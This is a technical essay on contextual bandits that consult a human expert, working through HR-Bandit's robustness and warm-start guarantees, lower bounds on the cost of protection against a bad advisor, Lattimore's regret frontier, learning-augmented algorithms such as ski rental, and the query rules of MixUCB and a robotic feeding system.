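The multiplier ρ is a constant, which accounts for the identity matrix that V starts from, plus the square root of the right-hand side. The determinant that limits the sum of the widths therefore also keeps ρ from growing quickly. *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses a more compact version of the same argument.

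HR-Bandit needs one such bound for each treatment, so it divides δ by K. If a bound fails, the proof does not limit the loss. But with δ = 1/T, such failures add at most the largest possible loss on one patient to the expected regret of the whole run.

The guarantee holds for any order of patients, including the worst one. But it assumes that the human doesn't falsify results or know something about a patient's outcome that the learner's features leave out. A later section covers these cases.

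### How much damage is possible?

A bandit with two actions and no contexts illustrates the general bound. One action is better by g = 0.5, and the human always proposes the worse one. Suppose the width after n plays is √(3.8/n) and Δ is so small that the learner keeps asking the human.

By the bound from the proof, the learner can play the bad action only while

0.5 < 2(1 + ζ) × √(3.8/n)

Solving for n gives n < 4(1 + ζ)² × 3.8 / 0.5², or about 61 × (1 + ζ)². Each play of the bad action loses 0.5. With ζ = 3 the learner can play it about 973 times and lose at most about 486. With ζ = 1 it can play it about 243 times and lose at most about 122. A learner without a human can play the bad action only while 0.5 < 2√(3.8/n), or about 61 times, and loses at most about 30.

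The number 3.8 is realistic. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011) gives a formula for intervals that hold in all rounds at once, even if someone decides at every opportunity whether to take another sample. For two actions with rewards between 0 and 1 and a confidence of 95%, their width is at most 1% above √(3.8/n) for any n from 2 to 1,000. For much longer runs, 3.8 would have to grow slowly with n.

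The learner plays the bad action 973 times only if both averages are as wrong as their intervals allow. After 973 plays of the bad action and 108 of the good one, the widths are about 0.06 and 0.19, so the bad action's average would have to be 0.06 too high and the good action's 0.19 too low. The gap between the actions would then appear to be 0.25 instead of 0.5.

A more typical case is one where both averages equal the true means. H then passes the overlap test as long as the two widths add up to more than 0.5. With ζ = 3, the width test lets the learner play the bad action nine times for each play of the good one. After 27 plays of the good action and 243 of the bad one, the widths are 0.375 and 0.125. The learner then plays the good action once more, the intervals separate, and it refuses the bad action from then on. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

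| | No human | ζ = 1 | ζ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most plays of the bad action under the proof | 61 | 243 | 973 |
| Resulting loss | 30 | 122 | 486 |
| Plays if the averages equal the true means | 15 | 61 | 243 |
| Resulting loss | 8 | 30 | 122 |

In both cases, a hostile human with ζ = 3 causes 16 times the loss the learner would have had alone. This factor is (1 + ζ)², whereas the general bound grows only with 1 + ζ.

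Both are correct, because they answer different questions. The calculation above fixes the gap and lets the run be as long as necessary. The general bound fixes the number of rounds and has to hold for every gap. A smaller gap costs less per play, but the learner takes longer to detect it. For a gap g, the loss is at most 4(1 + ζ)² × 3.8 / g, which rises as g falls. It is also at most g × T, because the learner can't play the bad action more than T times. For T = 10,000, the smaller of these two limits is:

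| Gap | No human | ζ = 1 | ζ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 30 | 122 | 486 |
| 0.156 | 97 | 390 | 1,560 |
| 0.078 | 195 | 780 | 780 |
| 0.039 | 390 | 390 | 390 |
| Worst gap | 390 | 780 | 1,560 |

(The table keeps 3.8 fixed, although a strict guarantee for 10,000 rounds would need a somewhat larger number.)

The losses have the ratio 1 to 4 to 16 in the first two rows but only 1 to 2 to 4 in the last row, where they are proportional to 1 + ζ. With a higher ζ, the most harmful gap is larger, and at smaller gaps the run ends before the human can use the extra trust. Setting the two limits equal gives a worst loss of 2(1 + ζ)√(3.8T), which grows with √T, as in the theorem. Slivkins derives the √T bound for ordinary bandits in the same way, from a bound that depends on the gap.

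To do the most harm over 10,000 patients, a hostile doctor should therefore propose a treatment that is worse by about 0.16, rather than the worst one available. The limit for a given gap applies to each bad treatment separately, so ten treatments with a gap of 0.5 could cause a total loss of up to about 4,860.

### "No worse than without the human"

Cao and colleagues prove that HR-Bandit has "the same convergence rate" as the learner alone. The regret bounds with and without the human both grow like √T, apart from logarithms, and the average loss per patient tends to zero in both cases. They also describe HR-Bandit's regret as "no worse than that of the standalone AI algorithm", even with a poor human, which is false if taken literally. In the example where the averages equal the true means, HR-Bandit loses 122 and the learner alone loses 8.

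The constant is larger and does not shrink with time. After 10,000 patients, the loss of 122 averages 0.012 per patient, compared with 0.0008 for the learner alone. After a million patients, both averages are negligible, but the first is still 16 times the second.

The constant also determines how many patients are needed before the theorem's bound is informative. Suppose there are five features, two treatments, ζ = 3 and a confidence of 95%, the feature and weight vectors have length at most 1, and the random errors are on the same scale as the rewards. No algorithm can then lose more than 2 per patient. The bound falls below this limit after about 9,000 patients without a human and about 275,000 with one. Actual losses are probably much lower than the bound, but a clinic with a few thousand patients can't use the theorem to estimate them.

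Early results can be much worse with an adversarial human than without one. In the same two-action example, 243 of the first 270 patients receive the bad treatment. All 270 would have received it if the learner had obeyed every proposal, so the two tests protect only one patient in ten. The learner alone would have given the bad treatment to about 10 of these patients, and would have reached its total of 15 only after thousands more patients.

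## How much can a good human help, and what does protection cost?

If the doctor's proposals are always close to the best option, HR-Bandit should lose less than a learner working alone, at least with the first patients. Cao and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind, but they need an assumption about the confidence intervals that fails in some very simple problems. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because an algorithm can only detect a bad doctor by trying options the doctor advises against, and those trials lose reward if the doctor is good.

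### The warm-start and improvement theorems

For both theorems, Cao and colleagues set the query threshold Δ equal to the expertise gap η (the most that any of the doctor's proposals can lose, so 0 for a perfect doctor). They also assume that all widths are comparable, meaning that no option's interval is ever ζ or more times as wide as another's. The loss on each patient is then at most

min(η, 2(1 + ζ) × CI(U))

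This is the warm-start theorem. The original statement has 2η, but the factor of 2 is unnecessary. For the first patients, CI(U) is large, so η is the smaller term and the doctor's skill limits the loss.

The second term comes from the overlap argument in the previous section. The first term takes three cases:

- The learner doesn't ask. U's interval is then at most Δ = η long, and U can't lose more than the length of its interval.
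- The learner asks and plays the proposal H. It loses at most η, by the definition of η.
- The learner asks and refuses H. Since all widths are comparable, H must have passed the width test and failed the overlap test. All of H's interval then lies at or below the bottom of U's, so U is at least as good as H and also loses at most η.

Summing over T patients gives the improvement theorem. Regret is at most ηT, and it is also at most the robustness bound from the previous section, so its order is

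min(ηT, d√(KT))

ignoring logarithmic factors. A clinic that always obeyed the doctor would lose up to ηT, and one that ignored the doctor would lose on the order of d√(KT). HR-Bandit's guarantee therefore matches the better of these two policies.

A clinic that was certain of η could get the same guarantee without any tests, by working out which of the two numbers is smaller for its expected number of patients and then either always obeying the doctor or always ignoring the doctor. HR-Bandit is more useful when the clinic is wrong about η, because HR-Bandit's robustness guarantee still holds.

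### When the doctor stops mattering

The two terms are equal when ηT = d√(KT), which gives

T = d²K / η²

With five features, two treatments and η = 0.1, this is 25 × 2 / 0.01 = 5,000 patients. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds develop like this:

| Patients | Obeying the doctor (ηT) | Learning alone (d√(KT)) | Smaller of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | 71 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 224 | 100 |
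| 5,000 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 2,236 | 2,236 |

After 5,000 patients, the guarantee is the same as for a learner that never had a doctor. The theorem doesn't show that the early benefit lasts, because the second term bounds the whole run and is no smaller after a good start.

The formula is more useful for comparing clinics than for predicting when a learner will overtake the doctor. Doubling the number of features makes the doctor useful for four times as long, and so does halving η. With the constants and logarithms included, and the same scales as in the previous section's five-feature example (ζ = 3 and 95% confidence), the two bounds cross only after about 270 million patients, because the bound for learning is very loose. A real learner would overtake the doctor much earlier, as the learners in the warfarin studies did.

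### Setting Δ without knowing η

If a clinic can't set Δ equal to η, the same proof still guarantees a loss per patient of at most the larger of Δ and η. This is because Δ matters only in the first of the three cases, where the learner doesn't ask and may lose up to Δ.

Setting Δ too low does not weaken the regret bound. At Δ = 0 the learner queries the doctor about every patient, and the bound of min(ηT, d√(KT)) holds for any η, but this takes more of the doctor's time. Setting Δ too high is worse for patients. If the doctor is accurate to within 0.02 and the clinic sets Δ to 0.1, the learner stops querying the doctor while its own choice could still be 0.1 below the best, so the guaranteed limit on the loss per patient is five times what it could have been.

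The definition of η is also demanding, because it refers to the doctor's worst proposal. The skilled doctor from the first section (q = 0.9) loses only 0.01 per patient on average, but each wrong pick loses 0.2, so η is 0.2. The theorem as stated then gives a bound 20 times the average loss.

This is easy to fix. In the second and third cases, the learner loses at most what this proposal would have lost. The average regret per patient is therefore at most Δ plus the doctor's average loss, or 0.01 when Δ = 0. So an occasional bad mistake doesn't prevent a warm start, provided the widths are comparable.

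### Are the widths comparable?

In the third case, the guarantee for good doctors covers only runs in which the width test, the main protection against bad doctors, never rejects a proposal. If the widths aren't comparable, the learner may reject an excellent but familiar proposal and play a much worse U.

In an appendix, Cao and colleagues derive comparable widths from two conditions. The learner must have played every action a similar number of times, up to a constant factor, and the patients on each action must be varied enough to give information about every feature. (Their formula for ζ takes the larger of the two resulting factors, though the argument needs their product.)

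When one action is best for everybody, the first condition can't hold for long if the learner succeeds. In a bandit without contexts, ζ = 3 means that no action may have nine or more times as many trials as another. With two actions, more than a tenth of all patients must then get the worse one. If it is worse by 0.5, the learner loses at least 0.05 per patient, or 500 over 10,000 patients, so its regret is linear. The condition fails even sooner if the learner follows a perfect doctor from the start. After eight patients, the untried action's interval is already three times as wide as the other's (using HR-Bandit's formula for the width with a constant ρ).

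In the appendix's example, the assumption holds because the learner picks every action with probability above some ε for every kind of patient. This learner also has linear regret. With ε = 0.05 and two treatments that differ by 0.2, it loses at least 0.01 per patient on average, however long it runs.

The assumption is more plausible when patients differ. Suppose each patient has two features, each following a bell curve around zero. Treatment A is better for patients whose first feature is positive, and B is better for the rest. A perfect doctor gives each treatment to half the patients. Those on A all have a positive first feature, but its size varies, and their second feature can be anything. The learner therefore gets information about both of A's weights and both of B's without giving anyone the wrong treatment. For any patient, the two intervals stay about equally wide. Cao and colleagues'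 simulations use synthetic patients of this kind, with five such features.

Each treatment has to be best for some patients, and those patients also have to differ from one another in every feature the model uses. Suppose the only features mark patients as younger or older, and A is better for all the younger patients and B for all the older ones. A perfect doctor never gives A to an older patient, so for older patients A's interval never narrows while B's keeps shrinking.

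### What a perfect doctor saves in a simple case

When the assumption fails, HR-Bandit still runs, and in a simple problem it is possible to calculate how much a perfect doctor helps. Take two treatments with rewards between 0 and 1, where one is worse by 0.1 for everybody. As in the previous section, let the width be √(3.8/n) and suppose that both averages equal the true means. The learner has tried each treatment once, asks about every patient, and the doctor always proposes the better treatment. The number of patients who have received the worse treatment is then:

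| Patients so far | No doctor | Perfect doctor, ζ = 3 | Perfect doctor, ζ = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 33 | 10 | 1 |
| 500 | 98 | 50 | 5 |
| 1,700 | 170 | 170 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 265 | 265 | 100 |

With ζ = 3, only 10 of the first 100 patients get the worse treatment, compared with 33 without a doctor. But the width test keeps sending a tenth of the patients to the worse treatment for as long as that treatment has the higher UCB. By about 1,700 patients, HR-Bandit has given it to exactly as many people as the learner alone would have, and from then on the two behave identically. In the very long run every column approaches 380, so the doctor only postpones these losses.

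With ζ = 3, the largest saving at any time is about 48 patients, or about 5 expected successes at 0.1 per patient. With ζ = 10, it is about 18 expected successes. By the previous section's calculation, a hostile doctor who always proposes the worse treatment raises the total loss from 38 to 608 for ζ = 3 and to about 4,600 for ζ = 10. A higher ζ increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm, but in both cases the harm is more than 100 times the benefit.

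A good doctor has limited room to help in this problem, because a learner with two actions and no features learns quickly by itself. With many features, learning would take much longer and a good doctor could save more. But the losses that remain with a perfect doctor are not only due to HR-Bandit's rule, since any algorithm with a useful guarantee against bad doctors has some losses of this kind.

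### Why every algorithm has to pay

The proof compares two possible worlds, each with two actions. Each reward is the action's mean plus normal noise with variance 1. In both worlds, action 1 has a mean of 0 and the human recommends it in every round. In the first world, action 2 has a mean of −g, so the human is always right. In the second, action 2 has a mean of +g, so the human is always wrong.

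The recommendations and action 1's rewards are the same in both worlds, so the learner can tell which world it is in only by playing action 2, which loses g each time if the human is good.

Let N be the number of times the learner plays action 2 in T rounds, G its regret with the good human, and B its regret with the bad one. In the good world the regret is g for each play of action 2, so G = g × E[N], where E[N] is the expected number of such plays in that world. If N is at least T/2 in the good world, the learner loses at least gT/2. If N is below T/2 in the bad world, it also loses at least gT/2. Therefore

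G + B ≥ (gT/2) × [P(N ≥ T/2) + Q(N < T/2)]

where P is the probability in the good world and Q the probability in the bad one. A learner that made both probabilities tiny would almost always know which world it was in. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality limits how small their sum can be. For any event A,

P(A) + Q(not A) ≥ ½ exp(−D)

Here D is the relative entropy between the two worlds, which measures how much evidence the learner's record provides on average. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the record's probability in the good world to its probability in the bad one, averaged over the records that occur in the good world.

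The proof of the inequality uses the probability densities p and q of a record in the two worlds. Each record contributes either p to P(A) or q to Q(not A), so P(A) + Q(not A) is at least ∫min(p, q). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (∫√(pq))² is at most ∫min(p, q) × ∫max(p, q), and the last factor is at most 2. The integral ∫√(pq) is the average of exp(½ log(q/p)) in the good world, which is at least exp(−D/2) by Jensen's inequality. Squaring this bound and dividing by 2 gives the result.

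It remains to find D. Plays of action 1 contribute nothing. Each play of action 2 contributes (2g)²/2 = 2g², because the two bell curves have means 2g apart. So D = 2g² × E[N], which equals 2gG, and

G + B ≥ (gT/4) × exp(−2gG)

The regret with the good human appears in the exponent because it is what the learner pays for evidence.

Take g = 0.1 and a million rounds. If the learner loses nothing with the perfect human, then G = 0 and B is at least 25,000. (In this extreme case the learner never tries action 2 at all, so it actually loses 100,000 with the bad human.) To do better with a bad human, it has to accept some loss with a good one:

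| Regret with the bad human | Least possible regret with the good human |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 16 |
| 100 | 26 |

A loss of 16 over a million rounds is small for the protection it gives. It comes from 160 trials of action 2, which are enough to tell −0.1 from +0.1 fairly reliably. For a fixed g, the loss grows only with the logarithm of T.

But the learner doesn't know g, and smaller differences take more trials to detect. If it must keep its regret with the bad human to 1,000 for every g, this protection adds at least 16 to its regret with the good human when g is 0.1, 33 when g is 0.03 and 44 when g is 0.011. Below that, the added regret falls again, because choosing the wrong action adds so little regret that the learner can stay within the limit without learning which action is better.

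The general relation follows by choosing the least favourable g. Let G and B now be the highest regrets over all values of g, and suppose G is at most B. Setting g = 8eB/T in the inequality (where e is about 2.718) gives

G × B ≥ T/(16e), or about T/43

provided B is small enough that this g is at most 1. If an algorithm's regret with a bad human is of order √T, its regret with a perfect human must be of order √T too in the worst case. HR-Bandit has such a robustness guarantee, ignoring logarithms. So the improvement theorem, which promises zero regret when η = 0, can't be true without an assumption that excludes this pair of worlds. Comparable widths exclude it, because a learner that follows the perfect human here never plays action 2.

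The same argument explains why variety among patients helps. In the example with two bell-curve features, a learner that follows a perfect doctor gets data on both treatments from patients who needed them, so it can check the doctor's advice without giving anyone a worse treatment.

### Lattimore's frontier

Bandit researchers knew well before HR-Bandit that trusting one option more than others can increase regret when another option is best. *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) considers a company that is trying new strategies and wants especially small regret if its existing strategy turns out to be the best. The clinic has the same problem when the doctor always recommends the same treatment.

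For each action i, let Bᵢ be the highest regret that the algorithm can have compared with always playing i. An ordinary algorithm treats all actions alike, and each Bᵢ is then about √(T(K − 1)). Lattimore asked which other combinations are possible and found that, up to constant factors, an algorithm can achieve a combination exactly when

Bᵢ ≥ sum of T/Bⱼ over all the other actions j

for every i (or Bᵢ is as large as T, which is no guarantee at all). With two actions this reduces to B₁ × B₂ ≥ T, the same relation as above apart from the constant. The lower-bound proof also compares worlds that differ in one action, but uses Pinsker's inequality in place of Bretagnolle–Huber.

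When there are more actions, favouring one of them increases the worst-case regret for others by more. Suppose there are ten actions and 10,000 rounds. Ignoring constants, an algorithm that treats all actions equally has a worst-case regret of 300 whichever action is best. Lowering this to 100 for one favoured action raises it to at least 900 for some other action.

To show that the frontier is attainable, Lattimore modified an optimistic algorithm to subtract a handicap of Bᵢ/T from each action's upper confidence bound and to give actions with a larger Bᵢ a smaller bonus for being unfamiliar. With 10,000 rounds, B₁ = 20 and B₂ = 500, the handicaps are 0.002 and 0.05. If the second action is better by only 0.04 per round, the learner may never switch to it, but it then loses at most 400, which is within the 500 allowed.

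In simulations with 5,000 rounds, this algorithm beat the even-handed version when the favoured action was best and did significantly worse otherwise. With ten actions, it did better only when the best action was one of its top two preferences. Lattimore calls the results "elegant, but disappointing".

They are disappointing compared with a related problem where the learner, unlike a clinic, sees the rewards of all actions in every round, including those it didn't play. There, an algorithm can keep its regret constant for one favoured action with almost no increase in its regret for the others. The two-world inequality allows this because the learner sees action 2's reward in every round, so D is 2g²T whatever it plays. For g = 0.1 and a million rounds, D is 20,000 and exp(−20,000) is effectively zero, so the lower bound becomes negligible.

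The lower bound also requires noisy rewards, because without randomness a single trial of action 2 would settle the question. The bound describes the worst case over all possible values of the means, so an algorithm can beat it if we know beforehand that small differences between treatments don't occur.

The same product appears in other problems where an algorithm tries to exploit a favourable situation without relying on it. In *Causal Bandits* (2024), the learner sees an intermediate result as well as the reward, which lets it learn faster in benign environments. If R₁ is the regret in benign environments and R₂ the regret in all environments, an algorithm can achieve, up to logarithmic factors, any pair where R₁ × R₂ is at least the number of actions times the number of rounds and each regret is at least its own usual minimum. With 100 actions, four possible intermediate results and a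 million rounds, the usual minimum is 2,000 in the benign case and 10,000 in general. An algorithm that gets the full benefit in the benign case can keep its general regret to about 50,000, five times the usual minimum.

### Consistency and robustness

Research on "algorithms with predictions" studies this trade-off outside bandits. An algorithm receives a prediction, usually from a machine-learning model, with no guarantee that it is right. Researchers divide the algorithm's loss by the lowest loss possible in hindsight. Consistency is the worst-case ratio when the prediction is correct, and robustness is the worst-case ratio for any prediction. Lower is better for both, and 1 is perfect. In HR-Bandit, consistency corresponds to the regret with a perfect doctor and robustness to the regret with an adversarial one.

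The standard example is ski rental. A skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $100, and doesn't know how long the season will last. Without a prediction, the best fixed rule is to rent for 99 days and then buy, which costs at most about twice the minimum. Suppose a forecast predicts a long season. A skier who fully trusts it buys on the first day. This is optimal if the forecast is right, but if the season ends that day, the skier has paid $100 instead of $1. A more careful skier buys on day 20. That costs $119, compared with a minimum of $100 if the season is long and $20 if it ends on day 20.

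These ratios, about 1.2 and 6, are the best possible combination. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (Wei and Zhang, 2020) shows that a deterministic rule with consistency 1 + λ has robustness of at least 1 + 1/λ when skis are expensive. The proof again uses two worlds that the decision-maker can't tell apart, here a long season and one that is about to end on the day the skier buys. A skier who buys early enough to benefit from a correct forecast therefore also buys early when the forecast is wrong.

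Randomizing the day of purchase improves the tradeoff between robustness and consistency but doesn't remove it. For a robustness of 3, the best deterministic rule has a consistency of 1.5 and the best randomized rule about 1.22. The tradeoff also depends on the problem. Wei and Zhang study a processor that schedules two jobs of unknown length, where the best ratio without predictions is 4/3. An algorithm for this problem can be perfectly consistent and still have a robustness of 2, so fully trusting the prediction can never do much harm. With n jobs, perfect consistency means a robustness of at least n.

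Predictions are rarely exactly right, so it also matters how quickly performance declines as the error grows. Benomar and Perchet (2025), in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, show that some algorithms with the best possible combination of consistency and robustness are brittle, meaning that an arbitrarily small error can reduce their performance to its worst case. One of their examples is a search for an object on a line, either left or right of the starting point. The searcher goes back and forth over growing distances, chosen so that one turning point is at the predicted location. If the prediction is correct, the searcher walks at most 3 times the distance to the object. If the object is just beyond the predicted location, the searcher turns round before reaching it and may walk 9 times the distance.

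The remedy is to aim a random amount beyond the prediction. With one setting of the randomness, the expected ratio rises from 3 to at most 4 for a correct prediction, but falls from 9 to at most 4.24 for a prediction that is 1% short. The worst case stays at 9.

When the widths are comparable, the bound in HR-Bandit's improvement theorem rises in proportion to η, so a doctor who is slightly wrong causes only a small loss.

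Consistency and robustness are both worst cases over all predictions, so a rule with the best possible combination of the two can still handle particular predictions badly. Li, Christianson and Li (2025), in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, look for rules with the best possible combination for each prediction separately. In ski rental, suppose the forecast is for 50 days, so the skier should rent. With λ = 0.2, the standard rule puts so much weight on this forecast that the skier doesn't buy until day 500. If the season lasts that long, the skier pays $599 instead of $100. Buying on day 100 would cost at most $199 when the forecast is wrong, and it is just as good when the forecast is right, because the season ends before the skier would buy.

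Li and colleagues find avoidable losses of this kind in standard rules for several problems, but in two-job scheduling the existing rule is already optimal for every prediction. Their approach suggests that a learner should vary its caution with what the human proposes. HR-Bandit does this only in part, because its tests depend on the data about each proposal but use the same ζ for every proposal, whether the worst plausible result is a slightly slower recovery or a serious loss.

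## When should the learner ask the human at all?

The two tests limit the harm a bad doctor can do, but every question takes the doctor's time, even if the learner doesn't use the answer. HR-Bandit asks only when the confidence interval for its own choice U is longer than the threshold Δ. Cao and colleagues prove a human-effort guarantee for this rule. If the data meet one condition, the learner accepts only a limited number of proposals, however many patients arrive.

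### When HR-Bandit stops asking

The learner stops asking about a treatment once it has enough data on that treatment for every kind of patient. Suppose n patients have received the treatment, and V summarizes their features as before. The smallest eigenvalue of V measures how much information the learner has in the direction where it has the least. The theorem requires this eigenvalue to be at least ωn^β for some positive numbers ω and β, so data must accumulate in every direction. In the first section's example of 99 younger patients and no older ones, the smallest eigenvalue is 1 and would still be 1 after a million younger patients, so the condition fails.

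If each list of features has length at most 1, the condition limits the length of any patient's interval to 2ρ/√(ωn^β). This is at most Δ once

n ≥ (4ρ² / (ωΔ²))^(1/β)

With β = 1, each new patient adds about the same amount of information in every direction, and halving Δ multiplies the number of patients by about four. With β = 1/2, halving Δ multiplies it by about 16.

Cao and colleagues note that β = 1 is possible if every treatment always has some chance of being chosen. Such a learner has linear regret when one treatment is best for everybody, as the previous section showed. But the theorem requires less, because n counts only the patients who received a given treatment. A learner can give a bad treatment to very few people and still meet the condition, provided those few differ from one another. The condition always holds in a bandit without contexts.

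### Two corrections to the theorem

The theorem limits the number of accepted proposals to K times a number n⋄, which is the largest of three quantities. Cao and colleagues define one of them, n̄, as the largest n for which

log(1 + n/d) ≤ Δ√ω × n^(β/2) / (6d)

(again for features of length at most 1). No such number exists, because a power of n eventually outgrows a logarithm, so the inequality holds for every large n. The proof needs the point after which the inequality always holds. Replacing "largest" with "smallest" would not fix the definition either, because n = 0 satisfies the inequality.

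Even with this correction, the formula is very pessimistic. With five features, two treatments, Δ = 1, 95% confidence, weights of length at most 1 and data spread as evenly as possible (β = 1 and ω = 0.2), it gives an n̄ of about 620,000 patients per treatment. Solving 2ρ/√(0.2n) = 1 directly gives about 920. Most of the difference comes from a step in the proof that replaces the square root in ρ with the much larger quantity under it.

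The second problem is more serious, because the theorem's limit does not depend on the trust parameter ζ. The proof shows that the learner stops asking about U once U's treatment has enough data. But an accepted proposal adds data to H's treatment, which may already have plenty. When the learner asks, U's width is above Δ/2. Passing the width test then guarantees only that H's width is above Δ/(2ζ), but the count uses Δ/2. If widths shrink like 1/√n, the learner can accept proposals for a treatment until that treatment has ζ² times as many patients as the count allows, or nine times as many for ζ = 3.

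For example, suppose two treatments are equally good, both averages equal the true mean, and the width is √(3.8/n) as in the earlier examples. With Δ = 0.2, the learner stops asking about a treatment after 380 patients have received it. If the doctor proposes treatment C every time and ζ = 3, the learner gives C to nine patients for each one who gets the other treatment. By the time 380 patients have received the other treatment and the learner stops asking, about 3,400 have received C. The printed formula is so loose that it may still hold here, but it fails when ζ is large enough.

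If ζ is at least 1, the corrected count limits the questions as well as the accepted proposals, because every question leads the learner to play an option whose width is above Δ/(2ζ), whether or not it accepts the proposal. This limit is useful because the doctor's time depends on the number of questions. In the example, there are about 3,800 questions.

The same reasoning gives a limit that needs no condition on the eigenvalues. The robustness proof showed that the squared widths, without their multiplier ρ, add up to at most 2dK log(1 + T/d). Each question uses up at least Δ²/(4ζ²ρ²) of this total, so

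number of questions ≤ 8ζ²ρ²dK log(1 + T/d) / Δ²

This limit grows like the square of log T. Cao and colleagues state a similar limit for *LIBRA*, but it fails there because the learner follows every answer. The width test makes it hold in HR-Bandit, apart from the factor ζ². With five features, two treatments, ζ = 3 and Δ = 1, the limit allows about 755,000 questions among the first million patients but only 1.35 million among the first hundred million. A hospital could not use these figures to schedule a doctor's time, but the limit implies that the share of patients the learner asks about tends to zero, even if the doctor is hostile.

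### MixUCB: handing uncertain cases to an expert

In HR-Bandit, the learner asks the human for a proposal and may refuse it. *MixUCB* (Su, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same asking rule, but for safety. When the interval for the learner's optimistic choice is at least Δ long, the expert takes over and the learner cannot overrule the expert's decision. Otherwise, the learner acts alone and can lose at most Δ on that patient, for the reason given in the section on HR-Bandit's rule.

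Since the learner plays whatever the expert chooses, it could get stuck in the same way as *LIBRA*, asking forever about an option that nobody tries. MixUCB avoids this by treating the expert's choice as evidence about the rewards. It assumes that the expert picks action a with a probability proportional to

exp(α × mean reward of a)

where α measures how rational the expert is. With treatments that work for 70% and 50% of patients, this gives:

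| α | Chance that the expert picks the better treatment | Average loss per question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.100 |
| 1 | 55% | 0.090 |
| 10 | 88% | 0.024 |
| 20 | 98% | 0.004 |

If α is known to be 10 and the expert picks A in 88% of similar cases, the learner can infer a difference of 0.2 between the treatments without any patient's result. MixUCB does this with logistic regression. It keeps one set of weights plausible given the rewards and another plausible given the expert's choices, and uses only weights in both. When the expert chooses another treatment over U, the second set shrinks, so U's interval narrows even though nobody received U.

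Su and colleagues prove that the learner asks at most on the order of d² log T / Δ² questions. They consider three kinds of answer. In the first, the learner sees only the expert's action, as when a doctor takes over a patient and the outcome never reaches the system. In the second, it also sees the outcome. In the third, the expert predicts the reward of every action. The bound covers the first two kinds, so by this analysis seeing the expert's choice matters more than seeing its outcome.

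To set Δ, they balance two losses. Let c be the expert's average loss per question. Ignoring logarithms, there are at most about d²/Δ² questions, which lose cd²/Δ² in total, and the other patients lose at most Δ each. The sum is smallest, up to a constant, at

Δ = (cd²/T)^(1/3)

and the regret is then of order (cd²T²)^(1/3). This is no worse than the bound for learning alone only if c is at most about d/√T. With five features and ignoring constants, the expert may lose 0.05 per question in a run of 10,000 patients, but only 0.005 in a run of a million.

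The strict requirement for long runs comes from letting Δ shrink as T grows. If Δ is fixed, the number of questions grows only with log T, so another bound in the same paper gives regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. A clinic that expects many patients and has a mediocre expert should therefore keep Δ fairly high.

The paper also has a formula for how large c can be for a given α, and that formula is wrong. If R is the highest possible reward and there are K actions, it limits c to

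R(K − 1) / (exp(αR) + K − 1)

For the two treatments above with α = 10, the formula gives a loss of 0.0006, but the true loss is 0.024. The proof assumes that the expert does worst when the alternatives are worth nothing. In fact, an expert of this kind almost never chooses a worthless option, and loses more through frequent mistakes between options that are fairly close in value. For two actions, the worst average loss is about 0.28/α when α is large, whereas the formula has it falling exponentially. An expert therefore has to be far more rational than the formula implies to meet the requirement for long runs.

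### What happens if MixUCB's expert is bad?

MixUCB can work with an imperfect expert if the expert's mistakes follow the assumed pattern. The expert must choose better actions more often than worse ones, and make fewer mistakes when the difference is larger. A doctor who always prescribes an outdated drug breaks this pattern. The learner would infer that the drug is the best one, and the set of weights based on the doctor's choices would exclude the true weights. The limit of Δ on the learner's own losses depends on that set containing the true weights, so even the decisions it makes alone would no longer be safe. If the learner also sees results, the set based on those results may eventually have no weights in common with the set based on the doctor's choices, and the algorithm has no step for handling this.

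An expert who picks at random (α = 0) causes a different problem when the learner sees only the expert's actions and not their results. The choices contain no information about the treatments, so the learner either asks about every patient or draws conclusions from noise. The limit on the number of questions can't hold for this expert, although the formula for the limit does not include α.

Su and colleagues' simulations show how much the expert's quality matters. The first had three actions, two features, 300 rounds and an expert with α = 1. The learner that saw only actions stopped asking after about 100 rounds, and the other two stopped within 30. The learner with predicted rewards for all actions earned more in total than an optimistic learner without an expert, but the other two earned less because the expert's own choices were poor. After they stopped asking, their decisions were about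 as good as those of the best linear model. MixUCB also avoided the very low rewards that the learner without an expert got at first.

Two further tests used medical data, one with records of 297 people who might have heart disease and the other with small scans that the learner had to sort into six types. The simulated expert always gave the correct answer. All the versions of MixUCB that learned from the expert's choices did well. The learner without an expert did badly, partly because it used a linear model of rewards. For the scans, even the best linear prediction of rewards, fitted with all the data in hindsight, earned about a tenth as much as the best linear rule for choosing the class directly. The advantage of MixUCB in these tests therefore came from both a perfect expert and a more suitable kind of data. The tests don't show how MixUCB would do with a doctor who makes systematic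 mistakes.

### Weighing a question against the user's workload

In these rules Δ is fixed, so the tenth question in ten minutes counts the same as the first. *To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) studies a case where this matters a great deal. A robot arm feeds people who cannot feed themselves. It has six ways to pick up a piece of food with a fork, and some foods are new to it. The person eating can tell it which way to use, but may not want to answer questions throughout the meal.

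The robot compares the action with the highest estimated chance of success (the favourite) with the one in second place. It calculates how much better the second could be in the worst case:

G = UCB(second) − LCB(favourite)

and asks if G is greater than w times the predicted workload of the question, where w is a weight set in advance. Suppose the favourite's interval is 0.65 to 0.95 and the second's is 0.15 to 0.45. Then G is −0.20 and the robot acts alone, since the favourite is better even in the worst case. HR-Bandit would ask here if Δ were below 0.30, although the answer could hardly change the decision. If the intervals are 0.40 to 0.80 and 0.30 to 0.70, G is 0.30, and whether the robot asks depends on how busy or tired the person is.

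The rule can defeat its own purpose because the robot uses the two highest estimates to decide whether to ask, but when it doesn't ask, it plays the action with the highest UCB. If the first example had a third action with an interval from −0.50 to 1.00, that action's estimate would be only 0.25, so it wouldn't affect G. The robot wouldn't ask, and would then try this action, the riskiest of the three, because its UCB would be the highest.

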